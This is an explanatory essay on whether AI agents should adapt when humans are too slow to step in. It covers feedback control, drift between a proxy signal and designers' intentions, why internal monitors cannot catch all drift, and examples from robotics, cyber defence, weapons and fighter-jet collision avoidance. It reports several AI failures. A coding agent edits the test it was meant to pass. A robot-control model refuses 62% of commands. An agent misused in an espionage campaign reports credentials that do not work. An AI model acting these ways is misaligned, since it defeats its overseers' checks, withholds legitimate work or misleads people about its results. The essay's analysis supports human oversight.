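# Fast adaptation in AI agents when humans are too slow to intervene: benefits, risks and unchecked self-correction

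## The case for fast adaptation and the case against it

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using what it observes along the way. A program that edits and tests software for an hour without help is an agent, and so is one that watches a company's network and cuts off a suspected intruder. Such systems often act faster than the people responsible for them can follow. Some also adapt, meaning that how they choose actions changes while they are in use. Adaptation is self-correction when the system itself judges that something is wrong and decides how to fix it.

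In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed out that people may be too slow to control a fast machine even when they are free to switch it off, much as a car can hit a wall before the driver reacts to seeing it. One response is to let the machine deal with the danger itself. Wiener instead concluded that if people cannot step in once the machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want.

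### The feedback loop

A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. This cycle is a feedback loop. Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop*, a tutorial on process control, writes the comparison as a subtraction:

$$e(t) = SP - PV$$

SP, the set point, is the target temperature, and PV, the process variable, is the temperature measured at time t. Subtracting PV from SP gives the error signal, the gap between what a system is supposed to achieve and what it observes. The thermostat acts on this signal: with a target of 68 degrees and a reading of 65, the error is 3 and the heater turns on.

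Feedback is useful because the device need not contain any account of why the room is cold. An open window, a frosty night and a failing boiler all produce the same kind of number, and the same action answers them. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, lists this robustness to uncertainty among the key properties of feedback, and warns in the same place that badly used feedback can make a system unstable and can pass sensor noise into its behaviour. One of the most common controllers therefore adds up three terms:

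$$u = k_P\,e + k_I \int e\,dt + k_D \frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term pushes against the present error but does not by itself bring it to zero. The second accumulates past error and brings the present error to zero once the system has settled. The third uses the rate at which the error is changing to correct for expected error. An engineer picks the three coefficients, and the controller keeps applying them even if they suit the building badly.

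### Action, method and target

A controller with fixed coefficients changes only its next action. If it could alter the coefficients after a week of overheating the room, it would be changing how it chooses actions. If it could replace 68 degrees with another temperature, it would be changing its target.

Wiener described the step from action to method using programs that played checkers. The simplest kind gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then chose the move with the highest total. A learning program stopped from time to time and used the record of past games to work out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, but its aim of winning at checkers did not change. The standard image for the next step, from method to target, comes from the organisational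 theorist Chris Argyris (1982) in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. He called it single-loop learning when an ordinary thermostat holds a room at 68 degrees, and double-loop learning if the thermostat questioned that setting.

Agents built on language models can change at all of these levels. An agent that tries a second command when the first fails has changed its action. One that saves a note to itself, writes a new tool or retrains its own weights (the numbers in its neural network that determine its behaviour) has changed its method. A coding agent that edits the test it was supposed to pass has, in effect, changed its target. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "self-evolving" for agents whose changes come from their own experience and persist into later behaviour, and it describes evolution with no human involvement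 as an aspiration rather than the norm.

Oversight is the ability of a responsible person to see what a system does and to stop, reverse or change it, and it matters more at each successive level. A bad action does its damage once, and anyone who knows the rule can see that it produced the wrong result. A bad method affects every action that follows, and the designers' test results are out of date because they tested the old method. A bad target changes the standard used to measure error. If a thermostat's set point slides from 68 to 80, the error signal reads zero at 80, so the device's own readings show no fault.

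Whether an AI system would ever change its own final goal is disputed. One view is that it would not, because abandoning a goal is a poor way to achieve it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) recounts this view but sides with Totschnig (2020), who replies that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence. This dispute concerns reasoned changes to an ultimate aim, but an agent's working target can also shift by accident, through a badly summarised instruction or a corrupted file. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take the practical position that people must keep the power to define goals, whatever else they delegate.

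### The argument for autonomy

Engineers argued for self-managing systems long before language models existed. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate without conscious attention. IBM published a manifesto that October. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) wrote that software now ran to tens of millions of lines, and that soon no administrator would be able to respond in time to rapidly changing and conflicting demands. Their detailed plan paired each component with a manager program that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it. In their example, an accounting system installs five new modules, detects faulty output from three of them within minutes, and immediately returns to the old version, a step called rollback. It then traces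 the fault to one module and sends a report to a human developer.

As premises, the argument for letting a system adapt without waiting for approval goes like this:

1. Some harms outrun people. The time to harm, from the first detectable sign of danger to damage that nobody can undo, is shorter than the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act.
2. Nobody foresaw some of these fast harms, so no fixed response (an automatic action that engineers specify and test in advance) covers them.
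3. A system that adapts while it runs can avert at least some of the harms that are both fast and unforeseen.

If all three hold, adaptation will sometimes prevent damage that people and fixed responses would both have let through.

Few people dispute that some harms happen too fast for humans to stop, though measured response times are needed to establish how common they are. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives a current example. An electricity grid under attack may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, but authorising that step takes minutes or longer.

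The need for speed alone, however, justifies automation but not adaptation. A fuse cuts the current faster than a person could, without learning anything, and a fixed rule could isolate the substation as quickly as an adaptive system. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish playbooks that engineers approve beforehand, systems that adapt to context, and fully agentic systems that select their own response, which they describe as largely conceptual or at an early stage. The case for adaptation also depends on the premise about unforeseen harms.

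That premise has decent support. Kephart and Chess observed that as systems become more interconnected, their designers can anticipate fewer of the interactions among the parts. Opponents can also be unpredictable. Someone who finds a trick that beats a rigid checkers program can use it in every game, but Wiener noted that the trick may stop working against a program that learns. The same applies to an attacker who has studied how a defender responds. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* adds that an adversary willing to forgo human review gains a large advantage in tempo, which makes the review both a safeguard and a handicap, but this is again an argument about speed.

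Unpredictability is also an argument against autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same observation as advocates of autonomy, that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take or every way it might fail. They conclude that humans should supervise agents more closely, because someone has to assess an agent's behaviour while it is running. Advocates of autonomy are thinking of unexpected events in the world, which the agent can respond to, while Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with unexpected behaviour by the agent itself, which will be more common in a system that rewrites its own method.

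The claim that adaptation can avert such harms is the weakest of the three. Learning needs trials, and there may be no chance for any when a harm is new, fast and irreversible. Wiener's example was nuclear war, which no machine could learn to fight from experience, because enough experience would probably have wiped out humanity already. Its builders would have to train it on a war game, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country.

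### The counterargument

That last example already contains the case on the other side, which also comes down to three premises:

1. Self-correction follows an error signal.
2. The error signal measures a proxy, a stand-in for what the designers want, because what they want is rarely something a sensor or a score can capture in full.
3. Without a check from outside the system, the gap between the proxy and the designers' intention can persist or grow while the error signal shows nothing wrong.

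A system can therefore succeed at every correction, by its own measure, and still serve its designers less and less. If it adapts faster, it drifts further from what they intended before anyone checks.

A thermostat can't correct an error its sensor doesn't detect. If the sensor hangs beside the radiator, it can read the target 68 degrees while the bedrooms are freezing. If it also reads one degree higher each winter as it ages, the house gets colder every year while the measured error stays at zero. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Kephart and Chess, who wanted self-managing systems, conceded that automation would reduce human errors overall but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying the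 goals.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most formal treatment of the premise about outside checks. It considers a monitor that reads only a system's internal record, meaning its inputs, states, outputs and logs. If two runs can leave identical records even though the system kept its goal in one and drifted from it in the other, the monitor must return the same verdict on both and so be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. In the paper's example, a complete scholarly reference with authors, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, and only a literature search can show whether it does. The paper also shows how quickly assurance fades between checks. If each step has at least a 95% chance of being right, given that all earlier steps were, the guaranteed minimum chance that the whole run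 is right falls to about one half after thirteen steps.

The proof rules out an internal monitor that is right in every possible case, but it leaves open how often such monitors are wrong in practice. How much real agents drift (gradually move away from what their designers intended) is an empirical question, although drift can happen fast. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts that Microsoft's chatbot Tay became abusive and racist after less than sixteen hours of adapting to its users. For Li and colleagues, an outside check can be an authenticated identity, a set of reliable labels or an authorised specification, rather than a person watching a screen, and machines can do the routine comparing. But they hold that human judgment remains indispensable for authorising and revising the agent's purposes.

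A reader can therefore accept all six premises. The two arguments conflict only where no outside check is fast enough to act before the harm and nobody can undo a mistaken adaptation afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the usual remedies, emergency kill switches and rollbacks, may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. It also notes that oversight can remove much of an autonomous agent's value.

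### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms for human involvement come partly from the debate about weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon has a human in the loop if it fires only on a person's command, and a human on the loop if it can fire by itself but a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. When applied to AI agents, the terms mean that a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop can interrupt the agent, and a person out of the loop does neither.

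These labels describe how oversight is supposed to work, and practice can differ. Human Rights Watch cites an American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells, whose operator has about half a second to veto the machine's decision. It classes that system as automatic rather than fully autonomous, but notes that a weapon with a person nominally on the loop can be effectively out of the loop if supervision is limited enough. Requiring a person to approve each action can also fail to ensure careful review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove inattention, but it fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic, which sells the product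 and chose the measures, also reports that automatic approval did as well as manual review or better on every measure it tested.

Experienced users seem to shift to on-the-loop supervision on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which they stopped approving each step, let the agent run for longer, and interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. This works only if they can tell that something is unusual. Otherwise, an off switch is of little use because they do not know when to press it. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no sense of position, so the patient cannot stand.

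A person can also be in the loop at one level of change but not another. A developer may approve every command a coding agent runs while the agent freely rewrites the notes that determine which commands it will propose later. In the grid defences that Yazdinejad and colleagues discuss, by contrast, people approve the design and its constraints beforehand but not each individual response.

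## When a human is too slow

Whether a particular harm outruns people depends on how its time to harm, H, compares with a person's response time, R, which is the sum of four parts:

$$R = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

The person is in time if R is smaller than H.

Splitting R into its parts is useful because each part has its own remedy. Suppose a server starts leaking customer records at three in the morning. The engineer on duty reads the alert at eight, works out the cause in ten minutes and shuts the server off in one. Noticing the leak took five hours, and a louder alarm would remove most of that delay. If the alarm had woken her at once but she had needed five hours to find out which of forty servers was leaking, she would want better diagnostic tools. A person is too slow only when all four parts are as short as possible and R is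 still longer than H.

Laboratory reaction times are a poor guide to how long a person needs to intervene. People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but they are waiting for that light and have only one button to press. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate time. In an emergency, a person can spend most of that time working out what is happening.

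### How long people take

Researchers have studied the problem closely in automated cars, because a car that reaches its system's limits may have to hand control to a driver who is reading. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and their times were longer and varied more when they had been reading a newspaper. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26.

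Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, and later when they were holding a device such as a phone. But a driver who takes over quickly may not yet understand the situation. She may grab the wheel within two seconds without having seen a motorcycle in the next lane.

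Pilots have more training but face the same delay. In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese, and its crew landed it on the Hudson River. The US National Transportation Safety Board later had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator. Some of those who immediately turned for an airport landed safely. One attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened and choose a course, failed.

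Because response times vary so much, a designer needs to know the share of occasions on which R is smaller than H, which an average response time doesn't show. If a car gives 8 seconds' warning and the average driver needs 5, drivers who need more than 8 will still respond too late.

### What waiting costs

That share makes it possible to put a price on waiting for a person. Let p be the chance that danger arises in any one operation, L the loss if nobody averts it, and h the share of dangers in which the person is in time. An automatic response averts a share a of the dangers, but it also triggers falsely in a share f of operations, at a cost of c each time. The expected losses per operation are:

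$$\text{waiting} = p\,(1-h)\,L$$

$$\text{automatic response} = p\,(1-a)\,L + f\,c$$

Suppose a danger arises in 1 of 1,000 operations and does 1,000,000 in damage unless it is stopped. If a person stops it in time in 20% of cases, waiting for a person leads to an average loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × 1,000,000, or 800 per operation. An automatic response that prevents 95% of the damage reduces that loss to 50. If it also triggers falsely once in 100 operations, at a loss of 5,000 each time, the false triggers add another 50. The total is 100 per operation, an eighth of the loss from waiting.

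Changing one number at a time can reverse the result:

| Case | Waiting | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 800 | 100 |
| Each false trigger costs 100,000 | 800 | 1,050 |
| False triggers rise to 16 in 100 operations | 800 | 850 |
| Danger arises in only 1 of 20,000 operations | 40 | 52.50 |
| The person is in time in 95% of cases | 50 | 100 |

When a false trigger causes a loss of 100,000, speed hardly matters. Even a person who was never in time would lose only 1,000 per operation, less than the automatic response's 1,050. Anyone arguing for an automatic response therefore has to show both that people are slow and that wrong actions do little damage or are rare enough to tolerate. With the starting figures, the automatic response triggers falsely about ten times for each real danger, so the people who live with it will mostly see it make mistakes.

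The figures for a and f come from testing, which complicates the comparison for adaptive systems. A fixed response keeps the false-trigger rate that engineers measured, at least while conditions stay the same, but a system that adjusts its own trigger changes that rate. If its error signal counts missed dangers and ignores false triggers, every step towards a more sensitive trigger registers as an improvement. With the starting figures, the automatic response stops being worthwhile once the false-trigger rate passes 15%, and someone would have to count false triggers separately to detect this because the error signal leaves them out.

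An average saving is little use to a company that would go bankrupt after a single loss of 1,000,000, because it may not survive long enough to benefit. If people could die, the calculation also requires putting a price on deaths, which is hard to defend. It also assumes that false triggers are accidental, but an opponent who learns what triggers a defence can trigger it on purpose.

### Language models can be too slow as well

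Simple control software can respond in milliseconds where a person takes seconds, but a language model is slower than that software because it produces its answer piece by piece, often on a distant server, and may call several tools before it finishes. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) measured this delay in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, a paper for a robotics conference held in September 2026. They gave four language models tools for moving a humanoid robot and reading its sensors, along with five safety rules. One rule required the model to stop if the camera disconnected. Others limited the robot to 30% of full speed when a person was within a metre and halted it when the person was within half a metre.

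The main experiment consisted of 40 text sessions, each with 100 scripted commands and synthetic sensor readings. The window for reacting to a disconnected camera was 500 milliseconds. With the whole conversation kept in memory, the three cloud models had median times per command of 4.4 seconds (GPT-4o-mini), 4.9 seconds (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.9 seconds (Gemini 2.5 Flash). A person walking towards the robot covers about six metres in 4.4 seconds. GPT-4o-mini took 13 seconds or longer on one command in twenty. Trimming the conversation history cut the three medians to between 3.7 and 4.5 seconds. The small open model qwen3:8b, running on a single local graphics card, had a median of 1.26 seconds, still two and a half times the window.

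These were small models, at least one of them from 2024, and the timings include waits caused by the providers' rate limits. Faster models would shorten the delay, but it would have to shrink by a factor of hundreds to match a certified protective stop, which reacts within milliseconds. The models were also slow to notice failures because they did not check the sensors between commands. If the camera failed just after one command, they could not detect this before the next.

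The fastest model was also the least reliable. Over five sessions with full history, qwen3:8b broke the safety rules 156 times, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. A larger local model, qwen3:30b, committed no violations in a later physics simulation, but only by refusing 62% of commands outright. In terms of the expected-loss comparison, it missed no dangers but raised false alarms most of the time. Gemini failed differently in an early run. When the camera disconnected while a person was nearby, it called the stop function hundreds of times without completing its answer, which left the robot unresponsive. Bajrami and colleagues then capped tool calls at 20 per command.

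They conclude that fixed monitors on board the robot should enforce any rule with a clear threshold and a short deadline. The language model would still make the judgments that no threshold captures, such as not handing someone a knife blade first. This narrows the argument for adaptive agents, because devices that do not reason or learn would handle the fastest harms. An agent built on a language model is more useful against dangers that take minutes to unfold.

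### The dispute over machine speed in cyber defence

Network intrusions often take minutes or hours, and security companies have made speed their main argument for AI defences. CrowdStrike, which sells such defences, tracks breakout time, the time intruders take to get from the first machine they enter to a second. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal groups in 2024 at 48 minutes and the fastest case at 51 seconds. Analysts have to rule out innocent explanations for an alert before disconnecting anyone, which they can rarely do in 51 seconds.

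Those figures cover all intrusions, whether or not the intruders used AI. *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes an intrusion campaign run largely by an AI system. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. At its peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also reported login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

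Automatic containment cuts a suspect machine or account off from the rest of the network without waiting for a person to approve it. If intruders can reach a second machine in under a minute, a person will seldom be in time. Isolating a laptop by mistake does little harm, because its user loses perhaps an hour of work and a technician can undo it. Automatic containment is harder to justify for a hospital's patient records or an electricity substation, where a mistaken disconnection may itself be disastrous. An attacker who cannot break into such a system might instead trick its defences into shutting it down.

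In *Machine Speed is a lie*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins (2026) rejects the premise that AI has changed the pace of attacks. Hutchins is known for stopping WannaCry, a 2017 worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. He points out that self-spreading attacks are decades old. The Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. At that rate, a defender who takes one minute to react faces about 130 times as many infected machines as there were at the start.

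Language models are among the slowest forms of automation. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. He adds that most criminals have not adopted generative AI, because they can buy ready-made tools that work better. PromptLock, which news sites called the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack. Hutchins recommends prioritising prevention over fast reaction, and says the defences that stop even the fastest attacks are not new and do not depend on AI.

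The worms he lists support his point about prevention. Six months before SQL Slammer appeared, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw the worm used, and it released one for WannaCry's flaw two months before that worm appeared. Anyone who had installed these fixes did not need to react within seconds. Prevention also weakens the economic case for automatic responses, since it makes real dangers rarer while false triggers continue. With the starting figures above, waiting becomes cheaper than responding automatically once real dangers occur in fewer than about 1 in 15,000 operations.

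Hutchins's history is weaker evidence that defenders can do without automatic responses. An infection that doubles every 8.5 seconds is too fast for a person to stop, whether or not AI is involved. Each of those early worms repeated a small set of tricks, so installing the right patches stopped it. The agent in Anthropic's account, by contrast, examined each target and worked out what to try next, which used to require a human hacker. Patching may not stop such an agent, because a patch protects only against a flaw that somebody has already found. Most criminals had not adopted AI by September 2026, but that could change, and Hutchins himself adds "at least not yet".

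WannaCry also shows that a person can still limit the damage from a fast attack. Hutchins activated a kill switch hidden in the worm's code, far too late to save the first victims but in time to protect the millions of machines it reached later. By the estimates he gives, the worm reached between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand because of the kill switch.

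### Attacks that leave no time to ask

Armed forces have long had to decide which weapons may fire without waiting for a person. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) generally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. It exempts some defensive systems from this review, including those that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases, vehicles or ships with people in them.

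A time-critical attack leaves a human operator too little time for even one decision. In a saturation attack, so many missiles or drones arrive at once that she can't decide what to do about each one in time. If she needs five seconds for each and twenty arrive within half a minute, she will have dealt with only six by the end of it.

A fast weapon qualifies for the waiver only if an operator supervises it and it is limited to materiel targets, meaning objects rather than people. Under the Department of Defense's earlier wording, such systems could select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A system exempt from the senior review must still go through realistic testing and allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons must also complete an engagement within the time and area their operators intended,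 or else break it off or ask for further instructions.

The directive is stricter about change than about speed. Senior officials must review a modified weapon again, before development and before fielding, if its algorithms differ so much that it falls outside what they approved. The armed services must also test any changes they make after the initial operational tests. A weapon that kept rewriting its own targeting method would be hard to fit into these rules. However, the Department of Defense excludes cyberspace capabilities from the directive, so the rules do not apply to automatic network defence.

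There is no agreed definition of how much human judgment is "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) lists the time available to engage as one factor, along with the weapon's function, its surroundings and the ways it might fail. It also describes a problem with deciding in advance, the obvious remedy when there will be no time later. For example, a commander might send a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the commander's approval covers searching for each tank, because the formation the commander judged to be a target no longer exists.

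These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and in late July Just Security described the update as still pending. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, asking what safeguards would apply if the new version shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

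### Slowing the process down

Designers can sometimes lengthen the time to harm enough for a person to react. The 30% speed limit in the robot study works this way. A robot one metre from someone and approaching at one metre per second makes contact in one second. At 30% of that speed it takes 3.3 seconds, which gives an alert person time to step aside but is still too short for a typical reply from the cloud models.

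Car regulators have taken a similar approach. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally keep driving safely for at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency procedure to stop. Ten seconds is too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, but the car can still stop safely because the procedure does not depend on anyone responding.

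The expected-loss comparison also applies to slowing an operation down. Suppose the delay raises the share of dangers a person catches from 20% to 95%. The expected harm falls from 800 to 50, so the delay is worthwhile if it causes a loss of less than 750 per operation. It is also better than the automatic response, which has an expected loss of 100, if the delay causes a loss of less than 50. Where many operations are routine, people can authorise a set of safe actions in advance, called an action envelope, and delay only the actions outside it.

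Slowing down suits many of the tasks people give AI agents, because the urgency often comes from the agent's own speed. When a coding agent deletes a customer database by mistake, there is no attack that requires a fast response. The loss happens quickly because the agent works quickly and the deletion takes effect at once. If the storage system keeps deleted files for thirty days, the time to harm goes from under a second to a month, and the agent can keep working at full speed.

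An emergency can also be handled with a fast automated response followed by a slower human one. Software can isolate a suspect laptop within a second, which stops any intruder from reaching other machines, and an analyst can then take an hour to decide whether to wipe the laptop or reconnect it. This works when the automated step is easy to reverse and keeps the danger from growing while the analyst decides.

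Some situations cannot be paused until a human is ready to act. Defenders cannot delay an incoming missile, and a pilot who loses consciousness in a dive may not recover before the jet hits the ground. Some fighter aircraft therefore carry automatic ground collision avoidance.

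## Fast responses fixed in advance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that takes control of an aircraft moments before it would hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Its rules are set in advance and do not change during flight.

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while distracted, disoriented or unconscious. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports 34 such crashes among US Air Force F-16 fighters between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Such a crash killed Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer in 2001. According to Air Force Reserve Command, George belonged to the squadron that later tested Auto GCAS, but his jet did not have it.

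### How the recovery works

The software continuously predicts the path the jet would follow in a recovery and compares it with stored terrain heights. It takes no action while that path clears the ground with some height to spare. When the path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the jet is clear, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also end the recovery at any time.

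Basic mechanics gives the height this takes. If a jet dives at speed v and at an angle γ below the horizon, and pulls n times the force of gravity at constant speed, it levels out after losing a height of

$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres of altitude during a 5 g pull. It also loses 177 metres for every second before the pull begins, so a pilot who took five seconds to react would need almost 900 metres more than software that reacts at once.

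Available reaction time is how long a pilot still has to start a successful recovery. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Air Force test crews use this measure. The crews treat more than 8 seconds as routine and less than 2.5 seconds as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system.

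Auto GCAS waits until this margin is almost gone, because fighter pilots often fly at the ground on purpose. A pilot attacking a ground target dives towards it and pulls out late, so a system that stepped in five seconds early would ruin the attack. Waiting this long leaves little height to recover if the terrain map or the predicted path is wrong.

### Preventing the crash comes third

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the three design rules of Auto GCAS in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not throw the jet out of controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second is not to interfere with low-level flight, ground attack, air combat or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

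This order determines what the software does when its data are doubtful. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that the system switches itself off if it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors. If it mistook an upside-down jet for an upright one, its "pull up" maneuver would steer the jet into the ground. Pilots are no worse off with an inactive Auto GCAS than they would be without one, but a wrong activation could kill someone who was in no danger.

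The rule against interfering also makes pilots less likely to switch the system off, as they do with equipment that keeps interrupting them. The override serves a similar purpose, because an alert pilot can cancel a mistaken recovery. The recovery doesn't need the pilot's consent, so it still works when the pilot is unconscious. The F-16 design also lets a pilot who is awake but can't tell which way is up start the same recovery by hand.

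### Why warnings were not enough

The Air Force had a working version of Auto GCAS in the early 1990s but halted the programme because of a study of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that study and found that it counted accidents without relating them to hours flown. After adding the flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too slowly, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

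A warning only helps a pilot notice the danger. A disoriented pilot still has to work out which way to pull, and an unconscious one can't hear the warning. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier research in which pilots quickly learned to ignore frequent false warnings or disabled the equipment.

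Information for the pilot can still prevent many crashes. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Viola (2026) credits terrain displays and portable devices with cutting the rate of fatal ground collisions in general aviation (mostly small private aircraft) by about 80%. A display lets an alert pilot steer away from a mountain minutes before reaching it, while Auto GCAS is for pilots who have missed that chance.

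### The record

During the test programme that ended in 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. DefenceTalk puts the number of recoveries at more than 2,000. Even if all 1,670 recoveries resembled real emergencies, this record would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence.

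The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in September 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then, while *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division repeated the higher figures in early December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. Both counts exceed the 10 people the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

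To count a save, someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, shouted at him over the radio to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright and climbed. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the software had done it. The two found out after the flight from the recording of the jet's head-up display.

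Lockheed Martin adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Crediting the system with saving him therefore assumes that he would not have woken and pulled up in time without it, which is a safe assumption with so few seconds left. A case with a distracted pilot would be harder to judge, because the pilot might have looked up a moment later.

The saves amount to about one pilot a year, compared with nearly two deaths a year between 1992 and 2004, so the count does not look inflated. A fall in ground collisions would be better evidence, because it would not depend on judging individual flights. FAA VAIL Project, which is developing open-source versions of the system, reports that F-16s with it went more than eight years without such a crash, but gives no accident data. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, which account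 for 75% of F-16 fatalities. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 deaths. However, AFRL helped develop the system, and the 98% is not a measured result.

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which cause about 24% of F-16 losses, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. AFRL has built a combined system for both ground and mid-air collisions, but it needs a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft that was not available for operational use when Wetsig wrote. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of jet.

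### A version for small aircraft

LeClair and colleagues connected NASA collision-avoidance software to a commercially available autopilot and flew it in a small aircraft for 61.3 hours over 53 flights. The system avoided the terrain when they recreated real accidents, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. The software uses run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches control from the usual controller, here the pilot, to a safer one.

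Light aircraft cannot climb as steeply as fighters, but they fly slowly enough to turn tightly. The software therefore predicts three escape paths, one straight ahead and one to each side, and acts only when the last usable path is about to close. LeClair and colleagues judged it acceptable for the software to activate while a disoriented civilian pilot still had 4 to 10 seconds to react.

They distinguish two kinds of unwanted activation. In a nuisance activation, the system works as designed but steps in when it is not needed, for example a little early over a ridge the pilot has seen. An erroneous activation results from a fault, such as a wrong height in the terrain database, and can steer a safe aircraft into danger. They proposed the following limits, adapted largely from the standards for systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

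| Event | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Nuisance activation in continuous low flight over mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
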